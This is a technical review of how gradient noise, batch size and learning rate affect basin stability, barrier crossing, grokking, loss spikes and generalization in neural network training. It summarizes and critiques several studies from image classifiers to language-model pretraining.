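Frankle and colleagues introduced a branching test in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019):

1. Train a network for k steps.
2. Make two copies and finish training each one with its own random batches.
3. Measure the error at points along the straight line between the two finished copies.

They called the network stable at step k if the error on the line rose by less than 2 percentage points. This is like a loss barrier on a straight line, but measured in error instead of loss. The table shows when each network became stable, as measured on test images.

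| Network | Stable from | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | the start | 0% |
| VGG-16 | step 1,000 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | step 2,000 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | epoch 28 | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | epoch 18 | 20% |

An epoch is one pass through the training data.

Stability is good evidence that runs do not often cross barriers late in training. After step 2,000, the two copies of ResNet-20 received different noise for the remaining 97% of the run and still ended in the same low-error region. If each copy had a 20% chance of moving to a region of its own, at least one would have done so in 36% of pairs. The test would not detect a move that both copies made in the same way.

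Instability early in training is much weaker evidence that noise carries networks over barriers. High loss along the straight line between two trained networks does not rule out a curved path of low loss, and Frankle and colleagues expected such paths to exist. Two runs can also reach different minima without climbing. The loss ¼(x² − 1)² has minima at 1 and −1 and a peak of height ¼ between them at x = 0. A run that starts at 0.001 goes downhill all the way to 1, and one that starts at −0.001 goes downhill all the way to −1. At a learning rate of 0.1, each run's distance from the peak at first grows by 10% per step, so the runs are far apart after about 70 steps.

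### How a single weight can separate two runs

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed the difference in noise between the copies by changing one slightly and then training both on identical batches in the same order. For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a change of 0.01% of the scale of the initial weights, made at the start of training, produced a large barrier on the straight line between the trained copies. So did changing a single weight. The same changes had much less effect when made only 0.5% of the way through training, and halfway through, only changes of about 10% of the initial scale produced a barrier.

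The copies can therefore separate even when their noise is identical after the initial change. The barrier was negligible just after that change and grew during training, which fits two runs that start on the same slope and descend by different routes. But neither the barrier nor the distance between the copies grew exponentially, so the example's single hilltop is too simple.

Kwok and colleagues also checked whether the two copies had reached the same solution with their nodes in a different order. Reordering the nodes to match did not lower the barriers. A better matching method might have lowered them, but the copies also differed in how their later layers represented the images.

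Noise scale affects the outcome of branching tests. Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf (2025), in *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers*, trained copies on different halves of a dataset and found that larger batches and smaller learning rates helped keep them in one linearly connected region. However, Kwok and colleagues found that larger batches and a slower initial rise in the learning rate made training more stable even when both copies saw identical batches. These settings change how strongly training amplifies any small difference, so their effect on branching tests does not measure how often noise carries a network over a barrier (thermal escape).

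Pretrained networks are usually much more stable, but longer pretraining does not always make them more so. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned a version of the language model BERT from checkpoints at 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million pretraining steps. On two of the tasks, the last checkpoint gave the largest barriers. They saw a similar trend when they fine-tuned OLMo, a text-generating model, on mathematics problems. They suspect that the most heavily pretrained models had fit their pretraining data too closely. Results on small image networks are therefore a poor guide to when a language model's final basin becomes fixed.

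### Switching off the noise at successive checkpoints

Full-batch descent gives a more direct test, because its endpoint shows which basin the weights started in. Yang and colleagues trained a small fully connected network on MNIST, using SGD with batches of 50 and a learning rate of 0.05. At successive checkpoints, they ran full-batch descent from the current weights. If the original run had also been noiseless, all these descents would have followed the same path to the same point.

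Yang and colleagues found that continuations from later checkpoints ended at flatter points with lower test loss, on average over 20 runs. They measured flatness as one over the geometric mean of the ten largest curvatures. The endpoints changed much less after a certain checkpoint, which they call the freezing time.

To decide whether two endpoints were in the same valley, they compared which test images each network got wrong. The similarity is the number of images that both get wrong, divided by the number that at least one gets wrong. If two networks make 200 mistakes each and share 150, the similarity is 150/250 = 0.6. The freezing time is the earliest checkpoint after which every pair of endpoints has a similarity above a set threshold. In most settings, it came by the time the network classified every training image correctly.

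Yang and colleagues then varied the learning rate from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size from 10 to 500, with 20 runs per setting from the same initial weights. Freezing came later at higher noise scales, with time measured as the number of steps times the learning rate. The final networks were also more widely scattered and, on average, flatter, but test accuracy varied only weakly. The best accuracy among the 20 runs improved with noise, but the best of 20 tends to rise with scatter even when the average stays the same.

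### Why later freezing could favor flat valleys

More noise led to flatter endpoints, even though it should weaken a preference for one valley over another. Yang and colleagues explain this with a model in which a single valley splits in two during training. The two branches are equally deep, but one is flatter. Both get flatter over time while the barrier between them rises. The noise is proportional to the curvature, so the flatter branch has a lower temperature and is harder to leave.

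Let γ be the curvature of the sharper branch divided by that of the flatter one, and let m be the barrier divided by the temperature in the sharper branch. If m is large and the weights cross often enough to settle into a steady distribution, the probability of finding them in the flatter branch is

P ≈ 1 / (1 + γ^(−1/2)·e^(−(γ−1)m))

For γ = 1.5 and m = 4, this gives a probability of 90%. Quadrupling the noise at the same stage of training lowers m to 1 and the probability to about 67%.

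But runs stop crossing the barrier only when crossing becomes slower than the change in the landscape. With more noise, this happens later, when the barrier is higher. In the model, quadrupling the noise raises m at freezing by ln 2, or about 0.7, which raises the final probability from 90% to about 93%. Noise helps in this model because it lets runs keep crossing for longer, but the benefit here is small.

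### Whether these moves crossed a barrier

The continuations show that noise changed where the network would end up, but not that the network crossed a barrier, because two networks in one connected region can make different mistakes. Hepburn and colleagues found that networks from the same linearly connected region share more of their mistakes than networks from different regions, but this is only a tendency. Yang and colleagues found barriers on straight lines between the endpoints of separate SGD runs, but they did not report barriers between the continuations from successive checkpoints of one run.

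Slow drift along a valley floor or rescaling of the layers could also make later endpoints flatter. Yang and colleagues attribute part of the increase in flatness to rescaling, but they argue that the rescaling affected all the continuations similarly and so cannot explain the differences between them.

Early in training, a run can change basins without climbing. While the loss is still higher than the pass between two basins, a sideways push can change which one the weights descend into. To establish that a run crossed between basins, one would have to search for a low-loss curve between successive endpoints. If the search found none, one would then compare the height of the pass with the loss at the time of the move to see whether the run had climbed.

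### A network placed in a trap on purpose

Grokking is a sudden improvement on new data long after the training loss has stopped falling. Researchers first demonstrated it in transformers trained on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. In *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks*, Ersoy and Wiesner propose that the delay is the time a network spends in a poor local minimum before noise lets it escape.

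They used a network with three layers and 170 weights. It was linear, meaning that the nodes apply no function such as max(z, 0). The task had two features to learn, with strengths of 0.9 and 0.8. A penalty on large weights, with strength β, creates the trap. If the network has learned a feature of strength s to the extent c, that feature's share of the loss is

½(c − s)² + (3β/2)·c^(2/3)

apart from a constant. Close to c = 0 the penalty rises very steeply, so an unlearned feature sits in a local minimum even when learning it would lower the loss.

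Ersoy and Wiesner trained a network with a penalty so strong that it lost the weaker of two features, then lowered the penalty strength, β, to 0.32. With a learning rate of 0.08 and batches of 64, the network stayed trapped without that feature for about 5,500 epochs and then abruptly learned it. Randomly initialized networks solved the same task in about 10 epochs. A network that had lost both features took more than 7,000 epochs to learn one and more than 10,000 in total to learn both.

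Kramers' law predicts that the logarithm of the escape time is linear in B/η, the batch size divided by the learning rate. Ersoy and Wiesner tested this at five learning rates from 0.0005 to 0.005, with 50 runs each, and found a close fit (R² = 0.991, where 1 is perfect). They varied only the learning rate, so the fit does not confirm the predicted effect of batch size. It is also weaker evidence of a barrier than it appears, because a process with no barrier, whose duration is proportional to 1/η, would have an R² of about 0.91 at the same learning rates.

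The slope of the line implies a barrier of 0.15, about 50 times the 0.003 that Ersoy and Wiesner calculated for the lowest path out of the trap. They attribute the difference to the curvatures in the other directions. But in Kramers' law for many dimensions, those curvatures multiply the escape time by a factor that does not depend on temperature, so they can shift the line up or down without changing its slope.

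An error in the temperature is another possible explanation. The estimate uses the trace of the noise covariance, which sums the variance in all 170 directions. If escape depends on the noise in only one or a few of them, the estimated temperature and the fitted barrier are both too high by the same factor.

The figure of 0.003 is also doubtful. The formula above implies that learning the weaker feature lowers the loss only if β is below (s/2)^(4/3), or about 0.295. At β = 0.32 the trap would have the lower loss, and the barrier out of it would be about 0.028. The caption to their plot of these runs gives β as 0.03 instead, so one of the stated settings may be a misprint. The barrier's height is therefore uncertain, though the runs clearly show long delays.

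### Does this explain grokking in ordinary networks?

In these runs, performance on the training data and on new data improved together, without the usual gap between them. Ersoy and Wiesner produced a gap by training a trapped network on only 25 examples. After about 1,500 epochs, its error on new data fell sharply towards its training error.

They list a batch size of 64 for this experiment too, which is larger than the training set of 25 examples. Unless they drew the examples with replacement, every batch contained the full set and had no sampling noise. Something else would then have caused the escape, such as slow descent from a point where the slope is almost zero. The penalty here was only 0.0025, which makes the barrier around the unlearned state extremely low.

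The experiments show that leaving a trap can look like grokking, but not that ordinary networks fall into such a trap. The randomly initialized networks did not. A linear network also cannot memorize its training examples the way larger networks do before they grok. Ersoy and Wiesner point to similar traps in nonlinear networks, but they measured escape times only in the linear one. They also mention other possible explanations, including slow, glass-like relaxation and differences between the training and test data.

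If sampling noise drives the escape that leads to grokking, doubling the batch size at a fixed learning rate should square the exponential part of the delay. Researchers can test this on ordinary networks. If a network still groks in a similar time with full-batch descent, which has no sampling noise, this explanation cannot be right.

### Exits caused by steps that are too long

Thermal escape and rare jumps both rely on noise to move the weights out of a valley. In the catapult mechanism, overshooting can do this without noise when the learning rate times the curvature exceeds 2. The loss rises, but in many networks the large steps also reduce the curvature. Once the curvature is low enough for the steps to shrink again, training settles in a flatter region.

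Gess and Heydecker (2026), in *Large Spikes in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, studied a linear network with one hidden layer of n nodes. It receives a single number x, and the correct output is always zero. Let f be the output for x = 1 and a the curvature. One step on one example changes them to

f ← (1 − ηax² + η²x⁴f²/n)·f

a ← a − (ηx²f²/n)·(4 − ηax²)

While f is small, a hardly changes, and each step multiplies f by 1 − ηax². Once f² is comparable to n/η, the curvature falls quickly. The table shows a run with n = 100, η = 1 and a single training example, x = 1. The curvature starts at 3, above the limit of 2.

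| Step | Output f | Loss | Curvature a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 1.59 | 1.3 | 2.99 |
| 7 | −8.90 | 39.6 | 2.48 |
| 8 | 6.09 | 18.5 | 1.27 |
| 9 | 0.62 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

The loss rises almost 8,000-fold and then collapses, and the curvature ends far below where it began. The run has no noise because there is only one training example.

In a model trained to output zero, a loss spike can move training from a sharp solution to a flat one even though no barrier separates them. Multiplying all the weights of a zero-loss solution by the same number between 0 and 1 keeps the output at zero and lowers the curvature, so a path of zero loss connects the two solutions. A spike is therefore not evidence that training has crossed a barrier, although it looks like a climb over one on a plot of the loss.

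### How noise makes spikes more or less likely

With several different examples, the factor 1 − ηax² varies from step to step. Whether the output grows or shrinks over many steps depends on the average logarithm of the factor's size:

G = Σ pᵢ · ln |1 − ηaxᵢ²|

where pᵢ is the probability of drawing example i. If G is positive, a large spike is almost certain. If G is negative but some examples have ηaxᵢ² above 2, a spike needs an unlucky run of draws. If no example exceeds 2, no spike can occur.

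Gess and Heydecker give an example in which SGD spikes and full-batch descent does not. SGD samples x = 1 with probability 0.6 and x = 3 with probability 0.4, at η = 0.3 and a curvature of 4/3. These inputs give factors of 0.6 and −2.6. G, the mean log of their absolute values, is about 0.08, so the output eventually explodes. Full-batch descent converges because it uses the average of x², which gives a factor of −0.68. In another example, full-batch descent spikes but SGD usually does not. Sampling noise can therefore cause or prevent this kind of exit.

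When G is negative, the probability of a large spike falls as a power of the network's width:

(n/η)^(−ϑ/2), where Σ pᵢ · |1 − ηaxᵢ²|^ϑ = 1

Hodgkinson and Mahoney's condition for the tail index of the weights has the same form. In one example, a network with 10¹² nodes still has about a 25% probability of a spike when ηa is 3.14 and ϑ is 0.10. The probability is about 0.5% when ηa is 2.60 (ϑ = 0.38) and about 1% when ηa is 3.95 (ϑ = 0.32), so spikes do not always become more likely as curvature rises.

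Gess and Heydecker prove that in a wide network of this type, a substantial fall in curvature without a large spike is exponentially unlikely. This result depends on their assumption that all the correct outputs are zero, which makes the gradient noise vanish at a perfect fit, so it cannot drive the slow drift along a valley floor that label noise produces. They also assume batches of one example and, for networks whose nodes output max(z, 0), a special choice of initial weights.

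Theories of slow escape over barriers let the learning rate η go to zero, while Gess and Heydecker keep it fixed and let the network grow, so their result does not contradict those theories. One can tell overshooting from slow escape by measuring the curvature just before the loss rises. If neither the full-batch curvature nor the curvature on single batches comes close to 2/η, overshooting is an unlikely cause.

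### Basin jumps in physics-informed networks

A physics-informed neural network learns to satisfy a differential equation, such as one describing a moving wave. These networks often train badly, and one possible reason is that they keep jumping between basins instead of settling in one. To test this, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared these networks with the image classifier ResNet-18 in *Unveiling Multi-regime Patterns in SciML*.

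They continued training after the loss fell below a threshold and recorded the length of every step. They fitted a power law to the reciprocals of these lengths and took a smaller exponent as a sign of more jumping. The physics-informed networks generally had larger exponents than ResNet-18, which suggests fewer jumps. Among these networks, those trained on the harder of two versions of the equation had larger exponents. For ResNet-18, the exponent dropped abruptly at large learning rates.

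This evidence is indirect. The reciprocal of a step length is large when the step is short, so the fit describes how common very short steps are. Many short steps could mean that a network barely moves between jumps, or only that it is slowing down. The comparison also cannot separate the effect of the landscape from that of the optimizer, because ResNet-18 used SGD while the physics-informed networks used L-BFGS, which estimates curvature from past slopes. L-BFGS used all the training points at every step here, so the physics-informed networks had no sampling noise to make them jump.

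Wang, Hu and colleagues also tested for a barrier by searching for a curved path between two solutions, which is better evidence than step lengths. They used a hard version of the convection equation, which describes a pattern carried along at constant speed. L-BFGS had found a solution with low training loss that was physically wrong, while a method that enforces the equation more and more strictly during training had found an accurate one. A curve between the two showed no barrier in training loss, although their errors relative to the true solution differed greatly. The failed network had therefore stopped where the training loss was low but not low enough to make the solution accurate, rather than being trapped behind a barrier.

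## Experiments that remove noise or add it on purpose

If gradient noise helps a network do well on new data, removing it should make the results worse, and adding more might make them better. Researchers have tried both, mostly on image classifiers trained on the same pictures many times. These comparisons can mislead if one method received more careful tuning or more computing time than the other, or if the network is much smaller than those used in practice. The network experiments in this section measured accuracy or loss on new data, and sometimes flatness. None tracked whether training escaped from a basin, and better accuracy doesn't prove that it did.

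### The gap between small and large batches

Keskar and colleagues (2016) reported that training with large batches led to sharper minima and worse results on new data than training with small ones. *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization* (Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues, 2021) reviews the work that followed. Hoffer and colleagues (2017) showed that better learning rates, more steps and changes to batch normalization reduced the harm from moderately large batches. Batch normalization rescales the signals inside a network using averages over a batch, so it depends on batch size. Shallue and colleagues (2019) found that large batches often work with the right learning rate, but that simple scaling rules do not predict that rate. Smith and colleagues (2020) still found a significant gap between large and small batches after searching a grid of learning rates.

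The gap is easy to reproduce without such tuning. Wang and Rhee trained the image classifier VGG11 on CIFAR-10 for 30,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.05. Test accuracy was 74.5% with batches of 100 and 69.8% with batches of 1,000. The large-batch networks were also about 50 times sharper, measured by the average change in training loss after adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every weight. Both runs took the same number of steps, so too few steps cannot explain these differences. But the large batches had a tenth of the noise scale, and Wang and Rhee did not retune the learning rate to compensate.

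### Training on the whole dataset at every step

Geiping and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the largest possible batch, all 50,000 training images, and compared it with a well-tuned SGD run that used batches of 128. They randomly flipped and shifted the images in both runs. Starting with the third row, each row of the table adds a change to the row above.

| Training method | Steps | Accuracy on held-out images |
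|---|---|---|
| SGD | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings and number of passes | 300 | 75.42% |
| Ten times as many passes, new learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty on blocks of 128 images, doubled learning rate | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Gradient penalty on blocks of 32 images | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Longer training and clipping closed about 91% of the gap between full-batch descent and SGD. With both changes, full-batch descent reached almost the same training loss as SGD (0.00173 against 0.0017). Most of the gap therefore came from poor optimization, and the remaining difference of almost 2 percentage points came from generalization.

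Clipping limited how far the weights moved when the gradient was large. It cannot have worked by removing extreme batches, because there was only one batch. Full-batch training was prone to sudden spikes in the loss, as happens when the learning rate is too high for the curvature. Matching SGD's noise scale would have required a learning rate of 39, but the learning rate in the final recipe peaked at 0.8.

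### A penalty that imitates the noise

The gradient penalty imitates an effect of taking SGD steps of finite length. Suppose SGD takes one step on batch A and the next on batch B. The first step moves the weights by −ηg_A, so the slope on B changes from g_B to about g_B − ηH_B·g_A, where H_B is the Hessian for that batch. On average over the two possible orders, the weights move by

−η(g_A + g_B) + ½η²∇(g_A·g_B)

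The last term pushes the weights towards places where the two batches have similar slopes. Over a whole pass through the data, SGD therefore behaves approximately as if it were minimizing

L + (η/4) · average of ‖g_B‖²

where the average runs over all batches. It splits into two parts:

average of ‖g_B‖² = ‖∇L‖² + average of ‖g_B − ∇L‖²

For two batches with slopes of 3 and −1, the average squared slope is 5, of which 1 comes from the mean slope and 4 from the variance between batches, which is the gradient noise. Full-batch descent implicitly penalizes only the first part. Geiping and colleagues restored the missing penalty on the second part by adding it to the loss. They computed it over fixed blocks of images, so it needed no random draws.

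This penalty also fits the theory of drift along a valley floor. With label noise of size δ at a perfect fit, the variance is δ²/B times the trace of the Hessian. The penalty is then ηδ²/(4B) times the trace, which matches what Damian and colleagues derived for small learning rates.

Adding the same penalty to SGD raised its accuracy from 95.70% to 95.81%, a gain smaller than the variation between runs. We would expect this if SGD's noise already provides the penalty's benefit.

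### Removing the remaining randomness

Randomly flipping and shifting the images also adds noise. To remove it, Geiping and colleagues made ten randomly altered copies of every image before training and then kept them fixed. Full-batch descent on this enlarged dataset reached 95.11% accuracy in a single run, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same images. Apart from tiny rounding errors, the only randomness left in the full-batch run came from the starting weights and the preparation of the dataset.

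Without altered copies, which method was more accurate depended on SGD's learning rate. Full-batch descent reached 89.17% and SGD reached 84.32%, but doubling SGD's learning rate raised its accuracy to 90.07%.

The full-batch runs needed about 20 times as much computation as SGD, because they made ten times as many passes over the data and the penalty roughly doubled the work per pass. On the tenfold dataset, they needed about 200 times as much. Geiping and colleagues call their method highly inefficient and do not recommend it for practical use.

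The experiments refute the claim that sampling noise is necessary for good generalization. The result holds across several networks, with the same full-batch recipe slightly beating SGD on ResNet-50, ResNet-152 and DenseNet-121. Noise may still be useful, as it gives a similar benefit with a small fraction of the compute. The experiments also leave open whether training needs to leave a basin, because the full-batch runs still had loss spikes, and overshooting can move the weights out of a valley without noise.

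### Noise that is strongest where examples disagree

The penalty on gradient variance may help because high variance can be a sign that a minimum exists only by chance. *A Bootstrap Perspective on Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lan, Schäfer and Liu, 2025) compares SGD to the bootstrap, a statistical method that estimates how much a result would change with new data by repeatedly sampling the existing data and measuring how much the result varies. SGD also samples its training data, and the gradients vary most where the solution depends on which examples were included.

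The test used surfaces with two coordinates. Each of 30 candidate functions had a minimum at (7, 7) and a second special point, usually another minimum, at one of eight other places. Each training set contained 30 functions drawn with replacement from these candidates, and the training loss was their average. By chance, some training sets had a deep minimum that the full set of functions did not share.

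In the main example, the spurious minimum at (7, 1) was deeper and broader than the one at (7, 7), and the slopes around it were smaller. SGD still ended at (7, 7). Its average test loss over 100 starting points was 5.3, compared with about 11 for full-batch descent and about 14 for full-batch descent with added Gaussian noise.

A simplified case shows why the two kinds of noise differ. Suppose that at some point near the spurious minimum, one function in five has a dip with a slope of 5 and the others are flat. The average slope is 1 and the standard deviation is 2. Near the genuine minimum, suppose all the functions have a slope of 1, so the standard deviation is zero. SGD's noise is then strong around the spurious minimum and absent around the genuine one. Gaussian noise of fixed strength disturbs the weights equally in both places, so it doesn't selectively push them out of the spurious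 minimum.

This is a problem for any theory that predicts where SGD ends up from the depth and width of the valleys alone, because both predict the wrong minimum here. However, the example has only two coordinates, and the result for Gaussian noise may depend on how strong the noise is. SGD also failed from some starting points.

Lan and colleagues connect variability to generalization through the approximation

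expected gap between test and training loss ≈ ½ · trace(H·V)

where H is the Hessian at the solution and V describes how far the weights shift when one training example is replaced. With a single weight, this is half the curvature times the average squared shift. Stretching the weight's scale by a factor c divides the curvature by c² and multiplies the squared shift by c², so the product stays the same. This avoids the main objection to curvature as a measure of generalization, provided that training finds the same functions after the rescaling.

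They bound this quantity by a sum of two parts. The first grows with the gradient variance accumulated during training, which SGD's implicit penalty reduces. The second depends on which examples are drawn at each step, and SGD does not control it. The derivation assumes that replacing one example moves the final weights only slightly, which is doubtful for networks early in training. Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single starting weight could lead to a large barrier on the straight line between the two trained networks.

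Lan and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, with a penalty for the second part. At low strengths, the penalty consistently lowered the average test loss over three runs compared with a baseline that had a tuned penalty on large weights. Training with the new penalty took about 2.2 times as long. The experiment supports using the penalty but doesn't show that noise steered the network away from a spurious minimum.

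### Adding Gaussian noise

Simple noise is a poor substitute for sampling noise in larger networks too. Geiping and colleagues added noise to their 300-step full-batch run, which had reached 75.42% accuracy without it. Noise of fixed strength lowered the accuracy to 61.41%, while noise that multiplied the gradient raised it to 79.25%. Both were far below SGD's 95.70%, although taking only 300 steps also hurts accuracy.

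Noise can be more useful when it changes where training measures the slope. Leblanc, Lebel and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Suffices for Parameter Noise Injection in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, add a random displacement Z to the weights, compute the slope there, and apply the resulting step to the original weights. On average, this minimizes a smoothed loss:

average of L(w + Z) ≈ L(w) + ½s² · trace(H)

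where s is the standard deviation of the noise on each weight. The approximation holds when s is small. The second term is a direct penalty on curvature. Larger noise also smooths out small features, such as the notch 0.01 across in the floor of the earlier example curve.

Giving each example its own displacement would normally require a separate copy of the weights for each one. Leblanc and colleagues avoid this by adding noise to the output of each layer instead, so one matrix multiplication can still handle the whole batch. If the weights receive independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, the output for an input x receives Gaussian noise of standard deviation s‖x‖. With s = 0.02 and ‖x‖ = 5, the output noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

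One experiment added noise to the weights of a small convolutional network trained with Adam on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes of images. Test error fell from 69.85% without noise to 62.41% with equal noise on every weight. The best of three schemes that varied the noise between weights reached 62.13%. That difference is too small to matter, since what appears to be the same equal-noise method gave 61.85% in another experiment in the same paper. Averaging the gradient over up to 128 displacements of the weights per step did not help either.

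The compute was nearly equal, because the simple method needs only one pass per step. But Leblanc and colleagues tuned the noise strength while keeping the learning rate fixed, and their network got 70% of its answers wrong, which left plenty of room for improvement. On two text-classification tasks, the noise reduced the error by at most 0.11 percentage points. The researchers did not test heavy-tailed noise, so the finding that simple noise suffices applies only to Gaussian noise.

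### Heavy-tailed noise made by hand

When Wang and colleagues tested the theory of rare large jumps on neural networks, they had to add the heavy tails themselves. They estimated the noise by subtracting the gradient on a large batch from the gradient on a small one. They then multiplied this difference by a random number with a power-law tail, which made the noise heavy-tailed without changing the average gradient. They clipped each step, and for the last 5,000 steps they switched to ordinary large-batch training so that the weights could settle.

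They compared this method with versions that lacked either the added noise or the clipping. The tasks were FashionMNIST with 1,200 training images, 200 of them with random labels; SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers; and CIFAR-10. The table gives the test accuracy from Wang and Rhee's 2025 repeat of the study, which used a tail index of 1.4 and five runs per setting.

| Task | Small-batch SGD | With clipping only | With heavy-tailed noise only | With both |
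|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 68.9% | 68.4% | 52.5% | 69.6% |
| SVHN | 85.9% | 86.0% | 30.5% | 88.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.5% | 74.2% | 40.1% | 76.2% |

Clipping made little difference to ordinary SGD. Heavy-tailed noise without clipping gave very poor results, even with a lower learning rate and longer training. Combining heavy-tailed noise with clipping worked best, as the theory predicts. The gain is clear on SVHN but within the uncertainty on FashionMNIST.

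The networks trained with both were usually flatter, by a factor of about 18 on SVHN. But on CIFAR-10, a second version of the method, which used the same small batch for the ordinary slope and the noise estimate, produced networks that were sharper on average than those trained with SGD (0.060 against 0.039), yet a percentage point more accurate. The uncertainty is large, but flatness did not reliably track accuracy even within this study.

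The noisy method used more compute per step than SGD. On CIFAR-10, each noisy step used two batches of 100 images and one of 1,000, while each SGD step used a single batch of 100. The extra images cannot fully explain the gain, since ordinary training with batches of 1,000 did worse than either method. Tuning is a bigger concern because small-batch SGD used the same learning rate as the proposed method. In Geiping and colleagues' experiment without altered images, doubling SGD's learning rate gained almost 6 points, over three times the gain from heavy-tailed noise on CIFAR-10 here.

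The original study also reported gains with altered images and a falling learning rate. Accuracy rose from 89.5% to 90.7% on CIFAR-10 and, with the larger network VGG16, from 56.3% to 65.4% on CIFAR-100. The large gain over a weak baseline on CIFAR-100 could mean that the noise helped a great deal or that the baseline needed better tuning.

### Heavy-tailed steps combined with Adam

In a later experiment, Wang and Rhee tuned the baseline more carefully, choosing Adam's learning rate and training length for three wide residual networks. They then used the same settings for a version that added a clipped heavy-tailed step after each Adam step, except during the last 40% of training.

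| Dataset | Adam | Adam with extra steps |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.4% to 93.6% | 94.5% to 95.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.5% to 75.4% | 76.8% to 78.2% |

The ranges cover the three networks. Accuracy improved in every case, and the networks were flatter in almost every case.

However, the extra steps also pointed downhill on average, because Wang and Rhee saved computation by no longer subtracting the large-batch slope. The new update adds the slope on one batch to the slope on another multiplied by Z, a random number that is always positive. If the underlying power-law variable starts at 1, Z averages 1.75, and before clipping the extra step is on average an SGD step with a learning rate of 0.275. The gains could therefore come from combining Adam with SGD, and ruling this out would require a comparison with a version that uses ordinary SGD steps.

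The extra steps also required two more batches each time, so the run used about 2.2 times as many gradient calculations as Adam alone. The best CIFAR-10 result, 95.1%, is below the 95.7% that Geiping and colleagues obtained from SGD on ResNet-18. The networks differ, but beating Adam on this task does not show that a method would beat well-tuned SGD.

### Heavy tails that fade during training

Gong, Batista and Lafaye de Micheaux (2025), in *Adaptive Heavy-Tailed Stochastic Gradient Descent*, start with heavy-tailed noise for exploration and gradually make it Gaussian. In the simpler version of their method, the tail index after t steps is

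α = 2 − exp(−kt)

so it rises from 1 towards 2 at a rate set by k. The adaptive version raises α as the measured curvature rises. This contradicts their own explanation elsewhere in the paper that sharp regions should get heavier tails. Their formula for the escape time is also exponential in the height of the barrier, although the theorem for heavy-tailed noise gives a power law in the width.

Gong and colleagues report gains of 5% to 20% in test accuracy during the early epochs on handwritten digits, SVHN and CIFAR-10. Their largest network was ResNet-50, with 23.5 million weights, and they averaged results over 15 random seeds. But they kept the learning rate fixed throughout each run and focused on the first few epochs. These gains may disappear by the end of training, particularly against a baseline with a good learning-rate schedule.

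Their most dramatic result was that networks could learn even when every weight started at zero, where SGD failed. In a network whose nodes output max(z, 0), zero weights make every hidden output zero and the slope for every weight zero. SGD cannot move because it has no slope to follow, not because it is trapped in a basin. Almost any small random displacement would get it moving, so the result doesn't show that heavy-tailed noise is better than Gaussian noise.

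### Warm restarts as a relative of basin-hopping

Engineers can also concentrate the noise in a few short periods. In Loshchilov and Hutter's SGD with warm restarts, the learning rate repeatedly falls and jumps back up, while the weights carry over from one cycle to the next. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2026) compares this to iterated local search, which applies the same loop as basin-hopping to discrete problems. Each new search should start far enough from the last solution to avoid returning to it, but close enough to keep what was good about it.

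On the earlier example curve, raising the learning rate from 0.1 to 1 for a while and then lowering it would let the weight leave the narrow valley and settle in the wide one. A second restart could move it back to the narrow valley, because warm restarts have no accept-or-reject step.

Shrink-perturb multiplies a network's weights by a constant, usually to make them smaller, and adds a scaled set of fresh random weights. Chebykin and colleagues use it in a method that trains a population of networks in parallel and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. When progress stalls, their method restarts half the population from shrunken and perturbed copies of good networks and the other half from random weights. Progress counts as stalled if the score stops improving or gains less than one standard deviation over a set interval.

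This method is closer to basin-hopping than warm restarts are, because it has a distinct perturbation and favors better results. Its total compute is also manageable, equal to eight full training runs. On eight image-classification and control tasks, it matched or outperformed earlier population methods on average. But it also changes the learning rate and other settings during training, so this result cannot show how much the perturbed weights contributed or whether they reached new basins.

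## Noise in language-model pretraining: how much, and when to reduce it

Most of the experiments so far trained image classifiers with many passes over the same images. In language-model pretraining, by contrast, the model learns to predict the next token in a body of text so large that it usually trains on each passage only about once. Every batch is new to the model, so the loss on it, measured before the update, estimates the loss on unseen text. The model has little chance to memorize its training set, so noise has little memorization to prevent.

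Noise could still matter if the loss landscape has several valleys, because it could lead training to a better or a worse one. The noise also never disappears, whereas it can when a network fits every example perfectly. Even an ideal model cannot predict with certainty which of several plausible words comes next, so the gradients from different passages continue to differ.

### Does noise change the route?

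In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2023) compared small and large batches on repeated data and on fresh data. They trained GPT-2-small, a language model with 124 million weights, and two image networks. When the data repeated, large batches did better at first but leveled off at a higher loss than small ones. With fresh data, large batches had a lower loss at any given number of steps.

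Low-noise runs might be ahead because they reach a better valley that noisy runs never find, or because noisy runs follow much the same route with some delay and extra loss. Vyas and colleagues call the second explanation the golden path hypothesis. To tell the two apart, they trained GPT-2-small with batches of 64 sequences (passages of fixed length) for 2,880 steps, then switched to batches of 512 without changing the learning rate.

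After the noisy run switched to a batch size of 512, its loss fell sharply and then followed the curve of a run that had used 512 from the start, shifted later by some number of steps. This is evidence that the noisy run had not entered a worse valley, where its loss should have stayed high. The delay means that the noise had slowed progress as well as adding fluctuations. For an image network trained on five million synthetic pictures, there was no delay. Switching from large to small batches raised the loss at once.

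After the switch, the model's predictions also became similar to those of a low-noise model at the same loss. The distance between them was no greater than the distance between the predictions of two low-noise models with different starting weights. Vyas and colleagues measured this distance as half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, so 60/40 and 50/50 are 0.1 apart.

These results are evidence against the idea that small-batch noise finds better basins in pretraining, because such a benefit should remain after the noise drops. They do not show that the runs ended in the same basin. The hypothesis concerns loss and predictions, and Vyas and colleagues note that a simple version of it fails for the weights. The large-batch runs also only approximated noiseless descent, since no run used the exact slope.

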